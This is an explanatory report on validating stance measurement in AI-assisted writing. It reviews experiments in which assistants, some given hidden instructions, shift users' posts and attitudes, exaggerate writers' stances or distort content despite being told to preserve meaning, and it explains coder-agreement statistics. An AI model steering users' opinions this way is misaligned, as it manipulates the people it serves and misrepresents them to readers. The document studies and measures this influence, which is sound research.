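# Validating stance measurement in AI-assisted writing

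## What does it mean for an assistant to push a stance into a text?

Stance measurement means working out which side of an issue a text takes and how firmly. Researchers have long applied it to political debates, online forums and tweets. They now also apply it to writing produced with an AI assistant, a system that suggests, drafts or rewrites text for a person, because the assistant may change the writer's position along with the prose. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives an imagined example. Someone drafts a social media post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." They click a button to improve it, and the assistant returns a post urging everyone to "embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning and revolutionize education". Both versions favour AI in schools, but the second does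 so much more strongly. The writer likes how it reads and publishes it.

Whether the assistant has pushed a stance into that post depends on what counts as stance and on what the writer would have posted if there had been no button.

### Stance, target and tone

A stance is the position a text takes toward a named target, such as a person, a policy or a proposition. The researcher has to fix the target first, because the same words can favour one target and oppose another. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), which reports stance labels for more than 4,000 tweets, gives this example: "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" The tweet favours the legalization of abortion and opposes the pro-life movement. It never mentions abortion, and about two thirds of the paper's tweets on legalization also lacked the obvious words,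 so readers had to infer the position.

A neutral stance is different from an unclear one. "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses" gives positive evidence of a balanced view. Mohammad and colleagues told their coders (the people who assign stance labels) not to count a tweet as neutral if it merely offered no clue to its stance. The coders found true neutrality in fewer than 1% of the tweets. An assistant might balance an argument or blur it until no reader could tell where it stood, and a single "neutral" label would not distinguish between the two.

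Stance is also distinct from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is positive in tone because it praises Bush, but it counts against Donald Trump. To test how well sentiment alone predicts stance, Mohammad and colleagues took the correct sentiment label for every tweet and converted it to a stance by whichever rule worked best for each target. Averaged over five targets, this scored 53.1 on a 100-point accuracy measure, against 40.1 for always guessing the target's most common stance. Pooled over all the tweets, it scored 57.2, against 65.2 for the same guess. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) reports that in two collections of tweets, more than half of those supporting a target used negative language.

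AI assistants change the tone of the writing they revise. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise student essays on self-driving cars. Positive wording became 37 to 54% denser, and negative wording 24 to 38% denser. A stance measure based on tone would register a change in these essays whether or not their arguments had changed.

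### Whose stance?

The stance a text expresses may differ from the stance its writer holds. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for 1,129 people who had answered opinion surveys and supplied their Twitter handles. With neutral answers excluded, about 30% of the users whose tweets looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in a survey. Some had presumably changed their minds in between, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because people's answers in two survey waves matched each other much better than their tweets matched their answers, over every gap in time.

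An assistant can shift both the stance a text expresses and the writer's own attitude. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant that argued one side. Coders judged the sentences of each post, and the writers later answered an attitude survey. Posts and survey answers both moved toward the assistant's side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which the writers' own attitudes shifted. The two outcomes are still separate, because a writer can publish a post that overstates their view without changing that view.

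Stance can also mean the position that readers perceive the writer to hold. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studies this perceived stance, and defines distortion as a change in how readers see the writer and the writer's opinions. In its data, writers who seemed clearer or more confident also seemed more extreme, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.60 respectively. An audit of texts usually aims to measure the expressed stance, but it depends on a human or automated reading, which may be influenced by polish as well as position.

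### Influence is a comparison

Influence, in this setting, is the difference between the stance of the assisted text and the stance of the text the same writer would have produced without that assistant. If S is the stance score of a text, the average influence over a group of writers is

average influence = average of [S(assisted) − S(unassisted)]

The stance scale runs from 0 (firmly against the target) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (firmly in favour). A positive result means that the assistant moved the texts toward favouring the target.

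The unassisted score is hard to determine. If a finished post scores 80 and its writer would also have scored 80 alone, the assistant's influence is zero. If the writer would have scored 60 alone, the influence is +20, and if 95, it is −15. We can't tell from the post which case is true, and a more accurate scorer wouldn't help, because the unassisted text was never written.

Researchers therefore use a stand-in for what a person would have written without the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned people to write with or without an assistant, so the group without one shows what the others would have written on average, though not what any particular person would have written. Röttger and colleagues had the same people produce both versions. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored human-written posts before and after a language model improved them, and subtracted the earlier score from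 the later one. All the models they studied introduced directional biases on contested topics, even when explicitly told to preserve the original meaning.

A draft is not quite the right baseline, however, because a writer with no assistant might have gone on to revise it. The student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used get round this. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 students had drafted an essay, received feedback from an expert and revised the essay themselves. The language models later revised the same first drafts with the same feedback, and the student's own second draft stands in for the unassisted text. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and mostly went the same way. (The measure here was a numerical summary of each essay's overall meaning, so the result concerns content in general and only indirectly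 stance.)

An assistant's stated opinion on a target is not a reliable guide to the direction in which it pushes texts, so eliciting that opinion cannot replace the comparison. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions that models expressed directly and the bias in their edits. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits tended to move people's posts against it.

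### The forms influence can take

The average above measures directional shift, which is movement toward one side of the issue, but it can miss many other changes. For example, one writer might be mildly against a policy and another mildly in favour.

| Writer | Score alone | Score with assistant | Change | Distance from 50 alone | Distance from 50 with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 | −15 | 10 | 25 |
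| B | 60 | 75 | +15 | 10 | 25 |

The two changes average to zero, so the assistant shows no directional influence. But both writers are now 25 points from neutral, up from 10. This is an extremity shift, a movement away from the neutral point on whichever side the writer is on. To detect it, the researcher has to average the distance from 50 with the assistant minus the distance without it, which here is +15. If the two score columns were swapped, this average would be −15, indicating drift to neutrality, and the directional average would again be zero. If the assistant had instead moved A from 40 to 50 and B from 60 to 70, the directional average would be +10 and the extremity average zero, so neither average can replace the other.

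Studies have reported stance shifts in both directions. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had language models write arguments from a given position on a five-point scale, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, then used a second call to the same model to identify the position from the text. Across 112 debate propositions, the most common error in seven of nine models was polarization, in which a moderate position was read as the strong one on the same side. In the other two, it was a flip to the opposite side. Readers in experiments by Röttger and colleagues also judged assisted writers to be more extreme.

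Abdulhai and colleagues found something like the reverse. People who relied heavily on an assistant for an essay on whether money leads to happiness produced a neutral essay 68.9% more often than people who had no assistant. But they had chosen to rely on it heavily. People with no firm opinion may be more willing to hand the essay over, in which case some of the neutrality came from the writers rather than the assistant. The tasks and models also differed, so the two sets of findings need not conflict. Still, it makes sense to look for shifts both toward a stance and toward neutrality.

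Making a text more certain is different from making it more extreme. "The tax may do enormous good" is extreme but tentative, while "the tax will certainly do a little good" is mild but certain. The polished post about education became more certain when it lost its "might". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a paper on language-model rewriting, calls this kind of change certainty distortion. A scale that runs from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" tends to mix certainty with extremity, since a coder could reasonably choose "agree strongly" for either reason.

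Finally, an assistant can change a writer's reasons without changing their position. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed a writer who shared the assistant's negative view of social media but thought they would probably have given a different reason for the harm without the assistant. That essay's stance score might not change at all. Across a larger set of sessions, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions from an assistant critical of social media, and 14.5% of the text that its users finally wrote. If many people use the same assistant, a public debate could narrow to a few arguments without any change in stance scores.

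### How the stance gets in

An assistant pushes a stance into a text most visibly through the suggestions a writer accepts. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, suggestions appeared in grey about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept them word by word with the tab key. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed the logs of 1,291 of those sessions and found that, for people with an assistant, accepted suggestions made up about 31% of the essay on average.

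Rewriting replaces more text at once, because the writer hands over a draft, or sometimes only a few bullet points, and receives a complete text. Even a narrow instruction does not reliably protect the content. In one of the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used, a student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". When prompted to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku returned a sentence saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready. The edit reversed the premise and removed the doubt but kept the conclusion, so it is not obvious what stance score the sentence should get.

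A writer can also take an idea from a suggestion and put it in their own words. Bhat and colleagues found that each suggestion a writer saw on a topic was associated with 1.95 more words on that topic typed unaided. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of composing something about it. Bhat and colleagues do not present these associations as strictly causal. The assistant continued whatever the writer had already typed, so some of the association may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions. The interviews do support an influence of the suggestions on writers. One participant said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the suggestions.

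Rejected suggestions can also influence a text. Another participant, whose assistant kept praising social media, wrote a more negative text in order to argue back. In such cases, the assistant may push the writer away from the stance it favors. A log of which words came from the assistant would miss this effect, as well as every idea the writer adopted and rephrased. Writers can't be relied on to report the influence either. One said they had not been influenced, since they had rejected some of the suggestions.

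### What the scores have to bear

Scores come from a scorer, which may be a coder, a stance classifier (a model trained or fitted on labelled texts) or an LLM coder (a large language model that follows instructions to assign stance), and every scorer makes errors.

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scorings of the same texts agree, and validity is how far a score reflects the stance it should measure. Coders who all mistook polish for conviction would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Differential error is scoring error whose size or direction differs between assisted and unassisted text. Scoring every text five points too favourably doesn't affect the comparison between the two, but doing so only for an assistant's smooth prose adds five false points to the assistant's measured influence.

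A small check by Liu and colleagues shows how easily an effect of scoring can be mistaken for an assistant's influence on a text. Nine people read 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written on the proposition that the use of AI should be abandoned. When the model had been instructed to disagree, the majority of readers never saw strong disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently labeled the same arguments that way, so the stance had been exaggerated in the scoring. When the instruction was to agree, the readers judged that all 20 arguments disagreed, so the error was in the writing itself. Anyone who had only the model's final labels would have counted both as changes in the message. One proposition and nine readers are weak evidence for any general rate.

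An audit, meaning a study that tests an assistant for influence, therefore has to show that the assisted texts differ in stance from what the same writers would have written without the assistant. It also has to show that the difference is in the texts and not in how the scorer reacts to assisted prose. The auditor has to name the target and the form of influence as well, because the average stance can stay the same while individual writers' stances change, as with the two writers who ended up at 25 and 75.

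## What have human readers detected in AI-assisted writing?

In two large experiments with nearly opposite designs, readers judged what position AI-assisted writing takes. Jakesch and colleagues gave an assistant a strong lean and had people label the resulting posts sentence by sentence. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary assistants with no instructed lean and had people rate whole paragraphs. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (2026) reports this second experiment, which is the study of perceived stance mentioned earlier. Readers saw a difference in both experiments. How much of that difference was stance depends on the questions they answered, and stance is hard to separate from the polish of the prose when readers rate whole paragraphs.

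### Labelling one sentence at a time

Jakesch and colleagues' assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which the researchers steered with instructions that the writers never saw. They placed one instruction before the writer's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. In early trials this failed when a writer argued strongly for the other side, because the model continued the writer's argument. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. They wanted the assistant to strongly favor one side because they were testing whether an opinionated assistant could shift people's views at all.

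Of the 1,506 writers, 507 wrote alone, 508 had the assistant that favoured social media and 491 had the one that criticised it. The researchers split the posts into 9,223 sentences and recruited 500 people online to judge them. Each judge read 25 sentences and chose one of four labels for each: social media is good for society, it is bad, it is both, or the sentence argues neither or is off the subject. "Social media also helps to create a sense of community" counted as good. Judging one sentence at a time keeps the task simple but can lose context. For example, the stance of "That is why I deleted my account" is clear only from the sentence before it.

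Some sentences received one label and others received two. When a sentence had two labels, they matched 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.) That is respectable for a choice among four labels, but it was measured on a minority of the sentences. The 500 judges labeled 25 sentences each, for a total of 12,500 labels. Labeling every sentence once took 9,223 of these, and some of the remaining 3,277 went to a sample of the assistant's suggestions, so at least 64% of the sentences have only one label. With about six sentences per post, the labels are adequate for comparing groups of 500 writers but are rather weak evidence about any individual writer.

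In a logistic regression, people with the supportive assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). Logistic regression normally produces ratios of odds, not of percentages. If these are odds ratios, favourable sentences made up 28% of the total in the control group and about 44% with the supportive assistant, while critical sentences made up 38% in the control group and about 55% with the critical assistant. If they were ratios of percentages, the assistant groups' figures would be 57% and 76%.

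### From sentence labels to a post score

To compare whole posts, Jakesch and colleagues counted each "good" sentence as +1, each "bad" sentence as −1 and everything else as 0, then averaged:

post score = (number of "good" sentences − number of "bad" sentences) ÷ number of sentences

The score runs from −1 to +1. Some invented posts show how it behaves.

| Labels of the sentences in the post | Score |
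|---|---|
| five "both" | 0 |
| five "neither" | 0 |
| two "good", two "bad", one "neither" | 0 |
| two "good", then three "bad" | −0.2 |
| four "good" | +1 |
| four "good", one "neither" | +0.8 |

A post that weighs both sides in every sentence gets the same score as a post on an unrelated topic. The post scoring −0.2 has the structure that the control group's posts tended to have, with two favourable statements, two critical ones and a critical conclusion. Most readers would call it critical, but the average places it only just below neutral because the conclusion counts no more than any other sentence. The score also ignores how strongly a sentence expresses its view. A sentence that finds social media mildly useful and one that credits it with saving democracy both score +1, so the score can detect a more one-sided post but not a more extreme sentence.

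Somewhere between a third and two fifths of the control group's sentences must have scored zero. The researchers put 28% under "both" and 11% under "neither". The estimate is a range because those shares, together with the 38% "bad" and 28% "good", add up to 105%, which is more than rounding can explain.

The last two rows of the table show that an aside lowers a post's score without weakening its argument, so an assistant that merely kept people on the subject would make their posts look more one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues found that each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 toward its own side (95% interval 0.25 to 0.33). If the odds reading above is right, extra sentences on the assistant's side account for about 0.16 of that, and the remaining 0.13 or so must come from fewer sentences for the opposite side. Fewer digressions would not produce that drop, so the assistants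 did influence the posts, even if the score exaggerates the effect a little.

In a five-sentence post, a shift of 0.29 is like moving one and a half sentences from neutral to the assistant's side. It equals half the standard deviation between posts. Answers to the attitude survey shifted less, by 0.22 standard deviations with the supportive assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The two instruments differ too much for an exact comparison, but readers of the posts would have overestimated how far the writers' opinions had moved.

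The researchers also checked whether people had accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. Those who spent less than 160 seconds on the post showed a shift of 0.38, while those who took four to six minutes still showed one of 0.20. Haste therefore can't be the whole explanation, although writers chose their own pace, so the difference may partly reflect what kind of person hurries. The shift was also present from the opening sentence onward, before the assistant had had time to persuade anyone. The labels can't show which arguments changed, but Bhat and colleagues later studied this by tracing topics through the same logs.

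### Could the judges see the lean?

In a planted-stance control, researchers give the assistant a known lean and test whether a scorer detects it. Jakesch and colleagues had set their assistant's lean, so they could run this test by mixing a sample of its suggestions into the labelling task. The judges labelled 86% of the assistant's complete sentences as supporting the intended side and 8% as arguing both sides. For sentences that a writer had started and the assistant had finished, the figures were 62% and 19%.

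Jakesch and colleagues used these figures to confirm that their hidden instructions had worked, which assumes that the judges were accurate. Using the figures to test the judges requires assuming that GPT-3 followed its instructions. The missing 14% may be sentences that the judges misread or sentences in which GPT-3 didn't argue the assigned side, and we can't distinguish the two from the percentage alone. The drop to 62% is probably due in part to the writers, whose opening words limited how the sentence could continue.

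The check shows that ordinary people can usually recognize a heavy lean from a single sentence. The experiment had no assistant with a mild lean, so it doesn't show how slight a lean the judges could still recognize.

The people using the assistant noticed far less. Only 10% of those who shared its opinion thought its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. More than half of those it contradicted called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, although judges found a lean in most sentences of the same kind. But a judge had to pick a side for one sentence, while a writer gave an overall impression after several minutes of writing. The survey item also asked about balance and reasonableness together, and a person may well find one-sided suggestions reasonable. Either way, users' impressions of an assistant are a poor substitute for scoring its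 text.

### Experiments that measured attitudes

The two later experiments on writers' attitudes came from an overlapping team and also used deliberately biased suggestions. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reported that participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The abstract does not specify whether judges, a classifier or something else scored the writing.

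The abstract of a later preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, presents only the survey as a measured result and gives biased viewpoints in people's own writing as part of the explanation for it. The abstract that *Science Advances* published in March 2026, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, also reports only the survey attitudes, and it omits the explanation about writing. This omission doesn't mean the claim about the writing was withdrawn. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, also said in an interview for Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that the suggestions led people to write in more biased ways. But that statement can't count as a case of readers detecting stance because it comes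 with no scorer, scale or agreement figure.

The evidence that attitudes shifted is strong. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before they began. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a survey scale of 1 to 5, than people who did not. The live suggestions had a larger effect than the fixed list.

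The second experiment had 1,097 participants, covered four topics (the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms and fracking) and used GPT-4 as the assistant. The researchers asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task so that they could measure how each person's opinions changed. Opinions moved toward the assistant's side in the groups that used it and did not change in the control group. Warning people about the bias, either before or after the task, made no difference.

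These findings did not require anyone to read an essay. In the first experiment, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words. This is the most awkward detail for stance measurement because, if their essays shifted as well, a scorer would have had to find the change in sentences the writers typed entirely themselves.

### Rating whole paragraphs

Röttger and colleagues studied AI assistants that they had not set up to favor either political side. They asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political propositions each, drawn from a pool of 100 balanced between left and right. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three assistants, versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT that were current in June 2025, then wrote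 a paragraph from only one of these inputs. The writer edited that paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

People finished their own paragraph before they saw the assistant's, so the assistant did not influence the comparison text. But the design covers only text that an assistant generates and a person approves, so it misses ideas that a person might pick up from suggestions while still writing.

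A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs. Each reader saw ten of them, with no information about who had written them and no mention of AI, and answered questions on 29 attributes, from the writer's position on the issue to the writer's likely income. There were 10,008 paragraphs, so each had about ten readers. For the attributes on a 0–100 scale, Röttger and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

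logit(expected rating ÷ 100) = a + b × assisted + u

Here *assisted* is 1 for an AI-assisted paragraph and 0 for the writer's own, and *u* adjusts for each reader's tendency to rate high or low. The logit of a proportion *p*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), keeps predicted ratings between 0 and 100. To convert *b* into points, the researchers averaged the difference between the model's predicted ratings for assisted and unassisted paragraphs.

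Readers rated assisted writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident (4.3 and 7.4 in the paper's first version). Other impressions changed more, with paragraphs seeming 9.0 points clearer and 22.7 points more informative in the first version's figures. All three assistants distorted ratings by about the same amount on average, and no two of them shifted a rating significantly in opposite directions.

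The extremity result does not distinguish left from right, and it applies to a selected set of texts. The researchers excluded from the main analysis the 708 cases (15.7%) in which the writer preferred their own paragraph outright, reasoning that people would not publish a text they liked less. The results held when the researchers included those cases, and when they used only the first paragraph each reader rated, before fatigue could set in.

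The results are slightly less certain than reported. In the first version, the regressions allowed for differences between readers but not between writers or propositions, because the fuller models did not converge reliably. Ten ratings of one paragraph are not independent evidence about an assistant, so a model that treats them as independent will usually overstate its precision. With this many paragraphs, that matters more for the smallest effects, such as a fall of 0.6 points in perceived fear, than for the shift in extremity.

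Writers edited only 23% of the assistants' paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the assisted version to their own 63% of the time. Yet when asked how acceptable it would be for an assistant to make their political stance seem more extreme, they gave an average rating of 35 out of 100. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those who saw a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme edited no more often than those who didn't.

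#### How much the assistant had to work with

The distortions were smaller when the assistant was given more of the writer's own text. They averaged 10.2 points across the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale when the assistant was given only the numerical rating, and 9.8 when it was given the bullet points. When it was given the full paragraph, they averaged 5.9 points if it was told to improve the paragraph and 4.5 if it was told to rewrite it.

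Those figures don't measure stance alone, since the average combines extremity with optimism, clarity, anger and the other attributes. (The 4.5 for rewriting is unrelated to the 4.5-point shift in extremity.) Röttger and colleagues report that the extremity shift was most pronounced with bullet points, and it was 7.4 points in a later sample that used only bullet points. An assistant that starts from a few notes has to supply the qualifications itself or leave them out. Its influence therefore depends as much on how it is used as on the model behind it.

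#### Were the assisted paragraphs more accurate?

A sympathetic explanation is that people may hold firmer opinions than they manage to put into words, and the assistant expresses them properly. In 52.1% of the cases where writers preferred the assisted paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph had.

Röttger and colleagues tested this by asking writers and readers the same questions, such as how confident the writer was. Readers' answers were further from the writers' own when the paragraphs were AI-assisted than when they were unassisted. So the assistants were not, on the whole, revealing convictions that the writers had failed to express. However, the comparison covers several attributes, so it doesn't establish that readers judged stance in particular less accurately. It also measures accuracy against the writer's opinion, so readers who correctly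 interpret a paragraph that overstates that opinion are counted as inaccurate.

### Extremity, confidence and clarity

Confidence statistically accounts for 36% of the variation in perceived extremity, and clarity for 27%. These percentages are the squares of the correlations given earlier, 0.60 and 0.52.

Several things could produce these correlations. People with strong views may write more confidently, in which case readers saw two real features of the text. Or readers may take a confident tone as a sign of a strong position, even when the arguments are moderate. The correlations could also come from how readers use rating scales. The same reader gave all 29 answers for a paragraph, and a reader who favors the ends of a scale will tend to use them for every question, which can make the ratings correlate whatever the text contains.

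The 4.5-point difference therefore supports the claim that assisted writers seem more extreme to readers. That may be all that matters to someone worried about how citizens see each other, because a false impression of extremity is harmful whether it comes from the argument or the tone. These ratings alone can't establish the stronger claim that the assisted paragraphs argue for more extreme positions, because an assistant that raised confidence by 7.8 points without changing any positions could still produce some increase in perceived extremity.

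Subtracting the part of the extremity shift that the confidence ratings predict would remove some real changes of stance along with changes of tone. For example, if an assistant deletes "in some cases" from "this policy is harmful in some cases", the sentence becomes more confident and also makes a bigger claim.

Röttger and colleagues' attempt to reduce the extremity shift gives better evidence. They recruited 769 new writers and tested two remedies, and a panel of 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs, with about five ratings for each. An instruction that described the problem and asked the assistant to preserve the writer's stance reduced the shift from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). Reranking, in which the assistant writes several candidate paragraphs and a separate model picks the one predicted to distort the stance least, reduced the shift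 to 3.4 points.

Reranking reduced the extremity distortion by 54.6%, but the confidence distortion by only 27.3% and the clarity distortion by 26.9%. If perceived extremity were just polish, all three should have fallen by about half, so readers must have been responding to something else in the paragraphs as well. Still, the more closely an attribute correlated with extremity, the more its distortion shrank. Writers' preference for the assisted paragraph also dropped, from 58.9% to 48.8%.

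### Predicting what readers will see

Röttger and colleagues trained two stance-scoring models from GPT-4.1 to select outputs. Both were reward models, which predict human ratings so that a system can select outputs people would rate a certain way. The first predicted the average stance readers would see in a paragraph it was given. The second predicted the average stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph, using only the bullet points, because a real assistant working from notes would have no finished paragraph to use.

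For each request, the assistant wrote two sets of five candidates. The system then compared each candidate's predicted distance from neutral with that of the writer's own paragraph:

δ = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |writer's predicted stance − 50|

A positive δ means the candidate looks more extreme than the writer would have. The system multiplied the size of the discrepancy by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, because more writers had objected to being made to look extreme. It then chose the candidate with the lowest result.

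Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70. A candidate at 78 has a δ of 8 and a penalty of 5.5. A candidate at 58 has a δ of −12 and a penalty of 5.4, so it wins even though it is further from the writer's position. A candidate at 30, on the wrong side of the issue, has a δ of zero and no penalty. Bullet points with a clear stance make such a reversal unlikely, but the formula does not prevent it.

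On texts held back from training, the model that scored paragraphs was off from the readers' average by 6.15 points, and the model that scored bullet points by 9.28. Both errors are larger than the 4.5-point shift in the main study, though the comparison is loose because the errors are in the position readers saw, while the shift is in how extreme that position was. A score that is typically off by six points can't show whether an assistant moved a particular paragraph by four or five. The average over thousands of paragraphs can be much more precise, provided the errors for assisted text don't tend in one direction.

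Reranking reduced the average shift despite these errors. An error in either model's prediction can make the system pick the wrong candidate for a particular writer, but to reduce the average shift, its picks only had to be less exaggerated on average than the paragraphs the assistant would otherwise have supplied.

Some of the 6.15-point error may come from the choice of raters. The model had to predict the average of about ten people's ratings, and ten other people would have produced a somewhat different average. The paper's main text gives no figure for how closely readers of the same paragraph agreed, so we can't tell how much of the error a better model could remove.

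## How much do coders agree about stance?

Ten people who read the same paragraph won't all place it at the same point on a stance scale. Agreement statistics measure how far apart coders are, which indicates how much a result might change if other people did the coding. Frequent disagreement means that some labels are wrong or that the texts have no clear stance.

### Percent agreement and kappa

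Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two coders give the same label. It is easy to understand, but even coders who never read the texts would agree some of the time. If each coder randomly labeled half the texts "stance" and the other half "no stance", they would match on about 50% of them.

Cohen's kappa, designed for two coders and labels with no order, removes this expected agreement:

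κ = (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if the two coders labeled independently but each kept their own overall mix of labels. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each label and adding the products gives *e*. Suppose two coders label 100 sentences and agree on 90.

| | Labels split evenly | 90% of labels are "no stance" |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "stance" | 45 | 5 |
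| Both choose "no stance" | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The coders disagree on ten sentences in each column, but kappa is almost twice as high in one as in the other. This difference is due to the prevalence effect, in which kappa falls as one label comes to dominate, even if percent agreement stays the same.

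### Statistics for other designs

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more coders. It is based on the share of coder pairs who chose the same label for each text. Four coders make six pairs, so a three-to-one split gives 3/6, or 0.5. The average of these shares across texts replaces *a* in the formula above, and *e* becomes the sum of the squares of each label's share of all labels given.

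Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels for the same text, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole set. In the nominal version, the distance between any two different labels is 1. For the sentences that were mostly "no stance", this version gives 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

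The ordinal version of alpha counts a disagreement between "against" and "in favour" as worse than one between "against" and "neutral". The gap between two labels is half the number of times coders used each of them, plus every use of the labels in between. If coders chose "against" 30 times, "neutral" 40 times and "in favour" 30 times, the gap from "against" to "neutral" is 15 + 20 = 35, and the gap from "against" to "in favour" is 15 + 40 + 15 = 70. Alpha squares these gaps, so here a disagreement between "against" and "in favour" counts four times as much as one between "against" and "neutral".

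For numerical ratings, such as a stance score from 0 to 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between texts ÷ (variance between texts + variance between ratings of the same text)

One version of the ICC measures absolute agreement, while another measures consistency and ignores any constant gap between coders. Suppose differences between texts contribute 200 to the variance in ratings, constant gaps between coders contribute 50, and everything else contributes 100. Consistency is then 200/300, or 0.67, and absolute agreement is 200/350, or 0.57. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a higher consistency figure shows that some coders systematically rate higher than others. In an audit, such a gap does little harm if every coder rates the same mix of assisted and unassisted texts.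 If a coder who rates high handles most of the assisted texts, the gap will look like AI influence.

| Design | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two coders label every text, and the labels have no order | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more coders label each text, always the same number, and the labels have no order | Fleiss' kappa |
| The number of coders varies from text to text, and the labels have no order | Krippendorff's alpha, nominal |
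| As above, but the labels run from one side to the other | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal |
| Coders give numerical ratings | Intraclass correlation |

### When one label dominates

Stance coding often produces lopsided labels, since many sentences in an ordinary post take no side. Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh in these cases and have proposed replacements. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets the expected agreement at the value for evenly used labels. With two labels, that value is always 0.5, so

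PABAK = 2a − 1

PABAK is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) reports it for two experts who checked 200 articles about the Russo-Ukrainian war for nine topics. The experts agreed on 85.7% of the yes-or-no decisions, which gives a PABAK of 0.71. But on average, both experts left a given topic off about 66% of the articles. Because these shared absences count as agreement, a rare topic can have a high PABAK even if the experts seldom agree on where it appears.

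Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Gwet assumed that coders are certain about most texts and guess only on the hard ones, and he treated an even mix of labels as a hint of guessing. If there are two labels and π is the average share of one of them, the expected agreement in the kappa formula becomes 2π(1 − π). This never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes more common than the other. For the same observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become less balanced, while kappa falls. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, the same set of ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

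Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 subtracts 2π(1 − π) from observed agreement, even though this is the rate at which independent coders would *disagree*. If two independent coders each mark 90% of sentences "no stance", we would expect them to agree on 82% of sentences and disagree on 18%, and AC1 subtracts the 18%.

| Coders' behaviour | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
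|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree on half of the sentences each marks "stance" | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| They label at random | 82% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| They never mark the same sentence "stance" | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

An AC1 of 0.78 looks respectable, but here it comes from two people who could have labelled the sentences with their eyes shut.

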